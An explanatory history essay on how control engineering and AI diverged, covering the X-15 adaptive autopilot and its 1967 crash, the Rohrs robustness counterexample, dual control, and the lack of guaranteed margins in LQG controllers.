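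Around 1970, a favourite exercise in AI laboratories was to have a robot rearrange labelled blocks on a table. If all that matters is which block stands on which, three blocks allow 13 arrangements and ten blocks allow about 59 million. There is no arrangement halfway between "A is on B" and "B is on A", so calculus doesn't apply. Each new block also adds variables, because it brings new relations with all the others. The program has to search, and the programmer's main problem is how to avoid examining most of the 59 million possibilities. The question of how much gain the program can tolerate before it becomes unstable doesn't naturally arise.

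Newell agrees, and he thinks the kind of system scientists use to build theories also shapes what they consider important. He adds that theories built on different kinds of system are almost impossible to compare. On this view, a control engineer and an AI researcher around 1965 were answering different questions.

But the mathematics doesn't divide the problems as cleanly as the textbook account suggests. Russell and Norvig list vision among the subjects that AI opened up, yet the people working on visual patterns in the early 1960s mostly used continuous variables. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that the same kind of learning rule, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, was central to both pattern recognition and adaptive control. So the difference in mathematics separates control from problem-solving AI, but it groups learning machines with control.

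### Aircraft and demonstrations

The two fields also answered to different people. An autopilot has to work on every flight, and an unstable loop in a chemical plant can cause a fire or an explosion. In 1967, an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot. Customers who might lose a crew want to know how a design behaves when the real aircraft differs from the model, and engineers can use gain and phase margins to show them.

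Early AI programs had an audience more than they had customers. Samuel's checkers program appeared on television in February 1956. Many educated people were sure that machines could never do certain things, and AI researchers responded by building machines that did them. A single success was enough to refute such a claim. McCarthy called this the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era. According to the history column in Communications of the ACM, textbooks repeated the same transcripts and anecdotes from celebrated demonstrations for generations, although the techniques worked only in very specific situations.

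Cardon and colleagues add that the builders of these programs also built the worlds they ran in. A chessboard or a simulated table of blocks changes only when somebody makes a move, and the program learns of the change without delay. Even Shakey, the robot that the Stanford Research Institute began building in 1966, operated in tidy rooms and could stand still while its computer worked out a plan. A machine balancing a broomstick can't pause to plan, because the broomstick would fall. Russell and Norvig write that AI was the only one of the neighbouring fields that tried to build machines to work on their own in complex, changing environments. As a description of the 1960s, this seems unfair to the designers of autopilots, which also had to work on their own in changing conditions.

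One objection to this explanation is that AI had the same customer, the armed forces. In 1964 Licklider justified the spending by calling AI a key to advanced command-and-control systems. But according to the National Research Council, for the first 10 to 15 years the leading researchers could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. When ARPA's expectations changed, the Shakey group drew substantial criticism despite its real achievements. So the customer mattered less than how soon it wanted usable results. Since ARPA chose to be patient, this explanation again depends partly on funding.

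### How it went in Moscow

The Soviet Union had some of the same ideas but different institutions. Its government funded cybernetics generously, which Umpleby attributes to some people's hope that it would supply the theory for running a planned economy. Control researchers did much of the country's early work on learning machines. Mark Aizerman, Alexander Lerner, Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and Yakov Tsypkin all worked at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, and Annaswamy and Fradkov count their work on pattern recognition as part of the history of adaptive control.

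Tsypkin argued in the 1960s that adaptation and learning were mathematically one subject. The simplest case is a machine that estimates an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. It moves its estimate all the way to the first measurement, half of the way to the second, a third of the way to the third, and so on. If the measurements are 3, 1 and 2, the estimates are 3, 2 and 2, which are the running averages. The shrinking steps let the noise cancel out. The quantity could be a property of an aircraft or a weight in a machine that recognises letters, and the same theorems give the conditions under which the estimate will settle on the right value.

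The example also shows how the needs of the two fields differ. After 100 measurements, the next one moves the estimate by only about 1% of the difference between them. Such small steps work well if the quantity stays constant, as the shape of a letter does, but they are too slow to follow an aircraft that has just changed speed. A control engineer would keep the steps larger and accept the noise.

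Vapnik and Chervonenkis studied the related question of when to trust a rule that fits the examples used to find it. They showed that if there are enough examples for the variety of rules being considered, the rule's error on those examples will be close to its error on new ones. Like a robustness result, this concerns the gap between performance in design and in use. But it assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, whereas a control engineer worries about a plant that has changed.

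The Soviet case seems to show that learning and control could have stayed together in America too, and to some extent they did. By Newell's account, American pattern-recognition researchers also ended up in electrical engineering. The Soviet chess program Kaissa, which won the first world computer chess championship in 1974, is a stronger comparison. It searched through possible moves much as American programs did, and by then its programmers were also working at the Institute of Control Sciences. Game-playing by search was as typical of AI as any work in the field, yet in Moscow it was done at a control institute. The mathematics did not prevent search and control from being studied in the same place. But Moscow had no well-funded rival institution that had made a separate name for this kind of work.

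### Operations research and the Lighthill report

At about the same time, AI also separated from operations research, which applies mathematics to decisions such as how to route deliveries or schedule a factory. In 1958 Newell and Simon published a paper in that field's main American journal, presenting their way of solving problems as its next advance. Simon recalled in 1987 that people had used the tools of both fields side by side on management problems in the decade after 1955. But he wrote that the fields separated after about 1960, and that new generations of scientists in each knew little of the other's techniques.

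Operations research was also separate from AI, even though much of it deals with discrete choices and searches through them, as AI does. This weakens the explanation that control engineering and AI separated because control engineering used continuous mathematics. In 1968 the builders of the robot Shakey published A*, a method for finding the shortest route. It ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If the estimate is always zero, A* is the same as an earlier method by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection with AI. People still learned A* as AI and Dijkstra's method as ordinary computing.

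Newell suggests another dividing line, between algorithms and heuristic programs, which he considers perhaps the most important of AI's first decade. An algorithm, as people then used the word, was guaranteed to solve the problem, or to solve it within a stated time. AI researchers wrote heuristic programs, which followed rules of thumb that often helped but guaranteed nothing. They needed such rules because nobody could search 59 million arrangements on a 1960s computer. Newell doesn't apply the distinction to control engineering, but it fits there too, since control engineers wanted a guarantee in the form of a proof of stability for a stated model. It even fits A*, which is proven to find the shortest route if the estimate is never too high, and which soon became a standard method well outside AI. Much of what AI researchers left behind was the habit of asking for guarantees. They had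 good reason, because the problems they cared about did not yet allow any.

The border between the fields was different in Britain. In 1973 the Science Research Council published a survey of AI that it had commissioned from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, meaning machines for particular industrial, military or scientific tasks, and of computer models that helped biologists and psychologists study the brain. The third part, building general-purpose robots, was supposed to unite the other two. He judged it a disappointment, largely because the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast with the size of the problem. He expected the useful work on automation to move closer to the industries and sciences that needed it, and the idea of AI as a single subject to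 fade.

Lighthill's report began a lean period for AI in Britain. It also comes close to testing McCarthy's claim about money, because in this case an established scientist from another field did judge AI for a funding body. McCarthy debated Lighthill on television and asked why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had not mastered turbulence in 100. McCarthy recalled that Lighthill said the physicists should give up on turbulence too, and that the BBC cut this reply from the broadcast. British AI survived, so the field didn't need patronage like ARPA's to exist, but without it AI was much easier to cut back and divide up.

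### An attempt to join them again

King-Sun Fu, an electrical engineer at Purdue University, tried to bring the fields together from the control side. In a 1971 paper in the journal that the IRE group had started, he described "intelligent control" as the area where AI and automatic control overlap. He included systems controlled by a person, systems controlled jointly by a person and a machine, and robots that work by themselves. In the last two, a computer would take over some of the recognising and planning from people, while ordinary feedback handled the movements.

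The timing was unlucky, because in 1971 IJCAI decided to stop accepting papers on pattern recognition, Fu's own speciality. He later helped to found an international association for pattern recognition, which gave researchers working between control and AI a third community to join. Pattern recognition did return to AI through robotics, and Newell dates that return to between 1965 and 1975. AI researchers needed it because a robot has to see a block before it can pick it up, but they could work on such tasks without bringing back stability theory as well.

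### What the citations show

In *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the rise and fall of the two approaches to AI. They collected two sets of publications from the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. The "connectionist" set, about neural networks, contains 106,278 publications that match terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". The "symbolic" set contains 65,522 that match terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp", McCarthy's programming language. They compared the number of cited publications in each set, period by period, from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks lead in the years of cybernetics, the symbolic approach leads from the early or middle 1960s until the early 1990s, and then neural networks lead again.

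They also took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and mapped the 100 most cited authors, linking those whom later writers often cite together. A clustering program split the map into two groups. One contains McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, along with critics of their approach such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The other contains the pioneers of deep learning, as well as Vapnik, from the control institute in Moscow.

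The study is limited as evidence about control engineering. Neither set of search terms includes "feedback", "stability" or "control", so it measures a split within what people now call AI. The early lead for neural networks also means little, because there was almost no symbolic work to cite before 1956. The date of the crossover is more useful. It matches Newell's recollection and comes before Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, so the book may have completed the decline of the first neural networks but cannot have started it. The crossover also falls in the years when ARPA funding and computer science departments both arrived, so their effects are hard to separate.

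The societies are the easiest explanation to rule out, because control's were founded too early to have caused the split and AI's too late. Mathematics best explains the first split between control and the problem-solving kind of AI, but Kaissa shows that the two could still have shared an institution. Separate funding and departments were probably needed to turn that split into two professions. ARPA's money let three laboratories grow without their neighbours' consent, and the departments trained students who had little reason to read the other field's journals. The difference in customers also helps, mainly to explain what each profession went on to learn. An engineer whose autopilot oscillated had to find out why before anyone would fly with it, whereas an AI researcher whose program failed on one theorem could demonstrate it on another.

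## 1957 to 1990: What control engineers learned from machines that adapt

A fixed gain suits a plant that behaves much the same throughout its operation, but the behaviour of the fastest aircraft of the late 1950s changed greatly during a flight. One example was the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and in a flight of some 12 minutes it could climb above almost all of the air, return and land. The same movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in thick air and did almost nothing at the top of the climb. An autopilot could measure the air and look up a suitable gain for each condition, a method called gain scheduling, but engineers needed a long time to work out the schedule for each new aircraft. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), contractors began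 in 1957 to study autopilots that would determine their own gains in flight.

*Adaptive Control* calls the early years of adaptive flight control a "brave era", when engineers built, simulated and flew their designs without analyzing whether the designs would be stable.

### The MIT rule

In 1958 Philip Whitaker and his colleagues at MIT proposed putting a model of the ideal aircraft inside the controller. The pilot's command went to both the real aircraft and the model, and the difference between their responses was the tracking error, e. An ordinary feedback loop flew the aircraft. A second loop around it adjusted the first one's parameters by what engineers came to call the MIT rule:

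dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is the parameter, γ sets how fast it adapts, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change if θ were slightly higher. If the error is positive and a higher θ would increase it, the rule lowers θ. The product e · ∂e/∂θ is the slope of half the squared error, so the rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error.

Programmers train neural networks in the same way and call it gradient descent. But a photograph of a cat doesn't change while the network's weights do, and the programmer can calculate the error that the current weights produce. An aircraft takes time to respond, so the error at any moment depends partly on earlier parameter values. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that engineers soon realised the MIT rule could cause instability, especially if there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

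In a simple case, the aircraft's response is θ times the pilot's command r, and the right value of θ is θ*. The error is then (θ − θ*)r, and its slope with respect to θ is r. If the controller applies the rule once a step, each step multiplies θ − θ* by 1 − γr². With γ = 0.3 and a command of 1, this factor is 0.7 and θ settles. With a command of 2, it is −0.2 and θ settles even faster.

If the error arrives one step late, as it did in the broomstick loop, the same calculation as before shows that the parameter settles only if γr² is below 1. A command of 1 gives 0.3, so the parameter settles. A command of 2 gives 1.2, so the parameter swings around its correct value, going about 9.5% farther each step. The designer chose γ, but the strength of the adaptation also depends on the pilot, who makes it four times as strong by moving the stick twice as far. In the fixed-gain loops considered so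 far, stability did not depend on the pilot's commands.

### Flying at the edge of oscillation

Honeywell's controller for the X-15, the MH-96, adapted more crudely. It compared the aircraft's turning rate with that of an ideal model, multiplied the difference by a variable gain, and used the result to move the tail surfaces. The higher the gain, the more closely the aircraft followed the model. The MH-96 therefore raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at what NASA called the critical gain, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

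This looks reckless, because a loop at its critical gain has no gain margin left. *Adaptive Control* offers a partial defence. Honeywell's original design always applied full power in one direction or the other, and its constant small oscillation automatically gave slower signals, such as the pilot's commands, a gain margin of 2.

For years the system worked well. Only one of the three X-15s had it, and that aircraft made 65 flights with it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two, which had fixed-gain systems. NASA found a substantial difference only where the air was thin, but this included the dangerous reentry into the atmosphere. During reentry, the MH-96 damped most of the aircraft's swings before the air thickened, while the fixed-gain system often left some for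 the pilot to correct. In a simulator, the MH-96 also coped with changes in aerodynamics that would have made the aircraft impossible to fly without help.

In practice, though, the gain was usually not near its critical value. The MH-96 gauged stability indirectly, by measuring how much a signal shook at certain frequencies. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements also shook the signal, which lowered the gain when it should have stayed high. At the top of the climb, where the tail had almost no air to push against, the gain rose to its maximum. It should have fallen as the aircraft came back into thicker air, but slack in the mechanical linkage hid the first signs of oscillation, so the gain stayed too high for too long.

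On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the incident that NASA describes in detail, the pilot gave a modest pitch command and some roll command while the pitch gain was far above its critical value. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the faster oscillation that the MH-96 was supposed to detect, so the MH-96 raised the gain further. The tail surfaces could not keep up with the electronics' commands, so each correction came late and the oscillation sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, the pitch oscillation left them no capacity for roll control.

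### The crash of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the aircraft's last flight, which Major Michael Adams piloted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The bomber releases the X-15 with all systems working normally. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip starts arcing. It disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes. |
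| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for a flight computer and his instruments. |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, banks too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right. |
| 10:32:28 | He reports that he has lost the automatic damping in pitch and roll. |
| 10:33:01 | Ground control tells him that his heading looks "real good". |
| 10:33:39 | He says the controls seem "squirrelly". |
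| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive at 45 degrees. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces from limit to limit at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce these events in a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault by making one of the two tail surfaces that controlled pitch and roll lose 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, paused at about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin while the gain system oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or Adams's recovery from the spin. The researchers conclude that the sudden fault made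 the aircraft behave too differently from the model its controller was based on, and that the MH-96 could not compensate by changing its gains.

The match is suggestive, but nobody measured an 80% loss, so it shows only that such a fault could have caused the crash. Dydek and colleagues write that no recorded data from the flight were available and that they relied on the radio transcript for the order of events. But Barshi and colleagues present data that the aircraft transmitted during the flight, including the history of the MH-96's gains.

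Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, give more weight to how the electrical and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions. They draw on reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the controller, and they also blame oversights in the cockpit's design. Barshi and colleagues explain one of these oversights, which involved Adams's main attitude instrument. It had two modes, one of which he used only occasionally. The evidence suggests that he left it in that mode and responded as though it were in the normal one. The ground controllers could have warned him. Their data became erratic a minute after launch, and one of them noticed that Adams seemed to have a control problem, but they kept telling him that all was well. Barshi and colleagues also fault the programme's managers, who did not require tests of the wingtip experiment under flight conditions because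 they did not consider it critical to the flight.

So adaptation did not start the accident and probably wasn't the main reason for the spin, but it had a much clearer role in the last 17 seconds. Adams had recovered from the spin, and Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the MH-96's oscillation. The system was known to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, the level it reaches during high-altitude flight. They think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control earlier in the flight, as he was supposed to do. NASA's 1971 account also attributes the final loss of control to the problem that caused the earlier roll incidents. *Adaptive Control* gives the opposite explanation, that the MH-96 increased its gain too slowly, but the NASA accounts fit the earlier incidents better.

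Limited surface speed and a tail shared between pitch and roll would have troubled any controller with a very high gain. Adaptation contributed to the failure by setting a gain that suited the thin air the aircraft had just left. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few crews have flown with such systems, so that record is only partly reassuring. NASA did not give up on adaptive control. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

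### Adaptation with a proof

By the time of the crash, some engineers were already looking for adaptation rules that they could prove stable. They used a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. To prove that a system settles, they had to find a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero when the system is in the desired state, positive otherwise, and always falling as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. In the mid-1960s, engineers began to choose the function first and then pick an adaptation rule that would make it fall.

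The broomstick shows how this works, this time with continuous corrections instead of steps. Let the error x grow at an unknown rate a, and let the controller push back with gain K, so that dx/dt = ax − Kx. The designer would like the error to shrink at the rate dx/dt = −x. This requires K = a + 1, which nobody can calculate without knowing a. Write D for the difference between K and this unknown right value. Then dx/dt = −x − Dx. As a Lyapunov function, take half the squared error plus a penalty for having the wrong gain:

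V = ½x² + D²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −x² − Dx² + (D/γ) · dK/dt

The designer doesn't know D, but can make the last two terms cancel by choosing the adaptation law dK/dt = γx², which leaves dV/dt = −x². V then falls as long as there is any error, and since V can't fall below zero, the error must shrink to zero whatever the value of a. The gain stops rising once the error is gone, and it need not have reached its right value by then.

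*Adaptive Control* compares this kind of Lyapunov law with the MIT rule in a slightly larger example, where the two are almost identical. The MIT rule needs ∂e/∂θ, which depends on the unknown plant, so engineers estimate it by passing the command and the output through a filter that behaves like the ideal model. The filter adds a lag to the adaptation loop. The Lyapunov law uses the same signals without the filter, so in this example the repair amounts to removing that lag.

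It took researchers until about 1980 to extend such proofs to plants where the controller can measure only the output. Dydek and colleagues later gave their simulated X-15 a controller of the newer type, and the aircraft survived the fault that had made it crash with the simulated MH-96. Unlike the old system, the new controller calculates how much of the error arises because a tail surface has reached its limit and subtracts that part before adapting, so its parameters don't respond to errors that no setting could have prevented.

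Dydek and colleagues conclude that with modern controllers all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". This goes well beyond their evidence. They simulated only one failure and did not include a pilot misreading an instrument. The new controller's guarantee also depends on assumptions about the aircraft.

### The Rohrs example

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) soon challenged those assumptions in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, which examined adaptive laws that researchers had recently proved stable. The group included Gunter Stein, who later explained the limits of the X-29. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the order of the plant, roughly the number of separate lags it contains. Real plants always have further small lags that nobody has modelled, and disturbances that nobody can keep out,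 such as hum from the mains supply. The group concluded that none of the laws "can be used with confidence" in practice.

In their best-known example, the modelled part of the plant has a time constant of one second, written in control notation as 2/(s + 1). The controller should make it behave like 3/(s + 3), which is three times as fast. The real plant also contains a small extra part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). Leaving this part out of the model seems harmless because it is well damped and about 15 times as fast as the modelled part.

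With fixed gains, the design is very safe by the usual standard, a gain margin of about 2. A feedback gain of 1 gives the modelled plant the desired speed, and even with the extra part included, the loop stays stable until the gain passes 17. But the adaptive controller changes the gain itself. Rohrs and colleagues added a wave to the command at 16.1 radians a second, or about two and a half cycles a second. At this frequency, the extra part makes the plant's response lag by exactly half a cycle, so the plant moves down when it should move up. Because the plant can't follow the reference model, the error persists, and the adaptation keeps increasing the gain until the loop becomes unstable.

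The gain can grow without limit because the controller computes it by multiplying the error by another signal and adding up the results over time. If both contain waves of the same frequency that are in step, the product of those waves is positive on average. With an error wave of amplitude 0.1 and a signal wave of amplitude 1, the product averages 0.05, so with γ = 1 the gain rises by 0.05 a second. If nothing else changed, the gain would go from 1 to 17 in 320 seconds. A smaller error wave would also get it there, but more slowly. Rohrs and colleagues therefore say that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain.

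Rohrs and colleagues found that a lasting disturbance at any frequency, even a constant one, could also cause instability. They considered this more worrying than the instability caused by commands at an awkward frequency, because a designer can filter the commands but can't choose the disturbances.

The broomstick shows how a constant disturbance can make an adaptive loop unstable. With a measurement one step old, the loop is stable for gains between 0.2 and 1. Suppose the gain starts at K = 0.6 and a draught adds one unit of error at every step. The gain adapts by a stepwise version of the Lyapunov law, rising at each step by 0.001 times the squared error. At first the draught holds the error at about 2.5, so the gain rises. The higher gain reduces the error, but never to zero, and the law cannot lower the gain, so it keeps rising and passes 1 after about 150 steps. By then the error has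 halved to 1.25, so anyone watching only the error would have seen only improvement. From that point on, any swing grows instead of dying out, and the larger errors raise the gain even faster. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the same drift in a similar simple system, where the parameter keeps rising for as long as the disturbance lasts.

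The Rohrs example started a long argument. The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), appeared with a commentary by Åström and an editor's note saying that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years. The original paper had said that instability would follow "with high probability", which was a judgement about practice, not a calculated probability. Still, it had exposed a real gap in the stability proofs, which were correct but covered only uncertainty about a plant's parameters, not about dynamics missing from the model.

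### Limits on adaptation

Some of the remedies restrict how the parameters may move. The table applies three of them to the drifting broomstick loop.

| Change to the adaptation law | Gain after a long draught | Remaining error | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes 1 and keeps rising | Grows without limit | The loop becomes unstable. |
| Never let the gain exceed 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | The designer has to know a safe range in advance. |
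| Let the gain leak away by 0.5% a step | 0.73 | 1.9 | In calm conditions the controller loses what it has learned. |
| Don't adapt while the error is below 4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | The designer has to know how large disturbances get. |

All three provide stability but allow a larger error. The leak, which engineers call σ-modification, has the most awkward side effect. If the draught stops, the error vanishes and no longer pushes the gain up, but the leak keeps lowering it. After about 260 steps the gain falls below 0.2, the stick starts to fall, and the controller has to raise the gain again while the error is growing. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, where programmers penalise large weights so that a network doesn't fit the noise in its data.

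A hard limit on the parameters, known as projection, is the simplest remedy to understand, but a general proof took decades. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved that projection keeps simple adaptive systems bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the Rohrs example, whatever the command. They describe most earlier answers to Rohrs as qualitative, or as valid only near the right settings. Even with their result, an aircraft could still swing widely within the bounds. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), an MIT doctoral thesis, derives conditions under which adapting is better than not adapting. Adapting is better when the neglected dynamics have little effect, because the controller can then learn what is unknown about the rest of the system.

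None of this gives engineers their usual gain and phase margins, which describe a loop with fixed parameters. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, points out that these margins apply to an adaptive controller only after its parameters have settled, so they are unavailable while it is adapting, often during a difficult manoeuvre. Anyone who wanted a safety margin for a self-improving AI system would face a similar problem. Dydek calculated substitutes numerically for the X-15, such as how much delay the adapting system could tolerate. He considered the lack of such guarantees the main practical obstacle to using adaptive control in aircraft.

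### Probing and caution

The other group of remedies gives the controller better information without changing the adaptation law. A command that varies enough to reveal every parameter is called "persistently exciting". A constant command can reveal one parameter and a single sine wave can reveal two, so a controller that has to estimate more parameters needs a command containing more frequencies.

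Good control tends to remove this variety. Suppose a controller has to learn both how fast the broomstick falls and how strongly the hand moves it. The true values are a growth factor of 1.2 and a hand strength of 1. With fresh measurements and a fixed gain of 0.6, each error is 1.2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 times the last. But a growth factor of 0.9 with a hand strength of 0.5 also gives 0.6, and so does 1.8 with a strength of 2. All three pairs fit the data equally well, however long the controller runs. It might settle on 0.9 and 0.5, for which the ideal gain would be 1.8, three times the current gain. With a measurement one step old, that gain would make the real stick unstable. *Adaptive Control* shows the same failure in a simulation, where the estimates never converge on the true values as long as the feedback is constant.

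The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum had described the underlying conflict in 1960. Every action of a controller that is still learning both moves the plant and produces information about it. Feldbaum called the problem of choosing such actions dual control. The controller has to probe the plant to learn about it, but too much probing disturbs the plant it is supposed to steady. It also has to be cautious because it might be wrong, and if it is too cautious it never learns to do better.

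Suppose a controller's wires may be crossed, so that a push of one unit is equally likely to raise or lower the error by 1. The error is 10 and stays there if the controller does nothing. A controller designed to minimise the expected squared error at the next step will do nothing, because any push raises that expected value. A push of one unit, for example, would leave an error of 9 or 11 and raise the expected squared error from 100 to 101. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the error stays at 10. But a single push would reveal whether the wires are crossed, and the controller could then remove the whole error at the next step.

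The best mix of probing and caution is usually far too hard to calculate for a noisy plant that has several parameters and keeps changing. Annaswamy and Fradkov call finding this mix the grand goal of adaptive control, and note that machine learning researchers know the same conflict as exploration versus exploitation. The MH-96 arguably probed for its critical gain throughout every flight, with very little caution.

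In the 1980s, manufacturers of industrial controllers adopted a more modest solution, automatic tuning on demand. One common type of tuner makes the plant oscillate slightly for a few cycles and calculates the critical gain from the oscillation. It then sets the controller's gain well below that value and stops adapting. If the plant changes later, somebody has to notice and run the tuner again, but because the gain is fixed between runs, engineers can check the control loop's margins in the ordinary way.

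## 1960 to 1990: Why the best controller may not be a safe one

Around 1960, while aircraft engineers were flying adaptive autopilots that nobody had proved stable, university researchers began to treat control as a problem of optimisation. Before then, engineers usually adjusted a controller by hand until it performed well enough and had enough margin. In optimal control, the engineer writes down a model of the plant and a cost for everything undesirable, and a computer finds the controller with the lowest cost. By 1978 control theorists knew that the best controller for the model might perform badly on the real plant.

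### The linear quadratic regulator

The standard method is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Its model describes the plant by a state, the list of numbers that determine what the plant will do next, such as a stick's angle and how fast it is tipping. The model is linear, so the state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the state itself and the controller's action. The cost is quadratic, because it adds up squared errors and squared effort over time:

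dx/dt = Ax + Bu

cost = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x is the state and u is the action. The matrices A and B describe the plant, and the designer chooses Q and R to set the penalties on errors and effort. Under these assumptions, the best action is always a fixed set of gains times the state, and a computer finds the gains by solving one matrix equation, the Riccati equation.

With a single state, the calculation can be done by hand. For the broomstick with continuous corrections, dx/dt = ax − u, the rule u = Kx makes an error of 1 decay at the rate K − a. If cost accumulates at the rate qx² + u², the total is (q + K²)/(2(K − a)), which is lowest at K = a + √(a² + q). For a = 1 and q = 3, the best gain is 3, with a total cost of 3. A gain of 2 or 5 raises the total to 3.5.

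The best gain also has a generous margin. The stick stays up as long as the effective gain exceeds a, which is 1 here, so the hand can lose up to two thirds of its strength. Since the square root is never smaller than a, the best gain is always at least 2a, and the hand can lose half its strength whatever value of q the designer picks. The gain has no upper limit, because a continuous correction without delay cannot overshoot. The earlier broomstick loop failed above 2.2 because it corrected in steps and could overshoot.

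Rudolf Kalman, who did much to found optimal control, showed in 1964 that every LQR with a single input shares these properties and also has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. They follow from an inequality he proved, which means that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended the result in 1977 to plants with several inputs, where all the gains or all the phases can change at once. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans showed in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (1980) that the guarantee holds only if the designer penalizes each actuator's effort separately. If the penalty includes products of two actuators' efforts, the margin can be arbitrarily small.

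### Adding an estimate

LQR needs a measurement of every number in the state, which is often impossible or too expensive. The usual solution is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and predicts what the sensors should read. When a reading differs from the prediction, the filter corrects its estimate of the state by a fixed multiple of the difference. The multiple depends on how large the designer thinks the sensor noise is compared with the disturbances that hit the plant. A larger multiple makes the estimate respond faster to real disturbances, but also makes it jump about more with sensor noise.

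If the noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the filter gives the most accurate estimate possible. The designer can then feed the estimate into the LQR rule as though it were the true state. This combination, called LQG for linear, quadratic and Gaussian, has the lowest expected cost of any controller. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, LQG became popular because it automated the design, handled plants with many inputs and outputs, and showed the best performance possible. Engineers used it in the space programme and in aircraft design, where they often had good models.

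On other problems the results were disappointing. *Editorial* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), the introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, describes a classified study of an LQG controller for the Trident submarine. The controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory.

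In 1971 two control engineers based in Britain, Howard Rosenbrock and Peter McMorran, warned that LQG ignored an essential requirement, an adequate margin when several gains change together. But by Safonov and Fan's account, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the older methods by 1975, and textbooks had reduced the phase margin to little more than a rule of thumb. Safonov helped repair the theory, so he has some interest in making the earlier neglect look bad, but Stein remembers something similar. In his whole education in the 1960s, Stein met one of the basic limits on feedback only once, in an optional reading. Researchers in a single field can evidently forget its lessons, which complicates any claim that AI researchers lacked those lessons because the fields split.

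### "There are none"

The Kalman filter obeys much the same mathematics as LQR, and Lehtomaki and colleagues show that by itself it has the same guaranteed margins against errors in its own loop. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose full abstract is "There are none," shows that the LQG controller, which combines the two, has no guaranteed margin, even though each part alone has a margin of 60 degrees.

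John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, proved this with an example that has only two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The plant is unstable. A disturbance w affects both of its states equally. The controller receives only y, a measurement of x₁ with sensor noise v. The actuator's true strength is m, which the designer assumes is exactly 1.

The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q means that the designer minds errors more. The strength of the disturbance compared with the sensor noise is σ. The optimal controller pushes with −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between y and the estimate of x₁. The gains are

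f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

With both q and σ set to 60, both gains are 2 + √64, or 10.

To find out which values of m the loop tolerates, Doyle wrote down the polynomial whose roots determine whether disturbances grow, as the roots of the quadratic did in the broomstick loop with delay. A loop like this can be stable only if all the coefficients of its polynomial are positive. Only the last two contain m:

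d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

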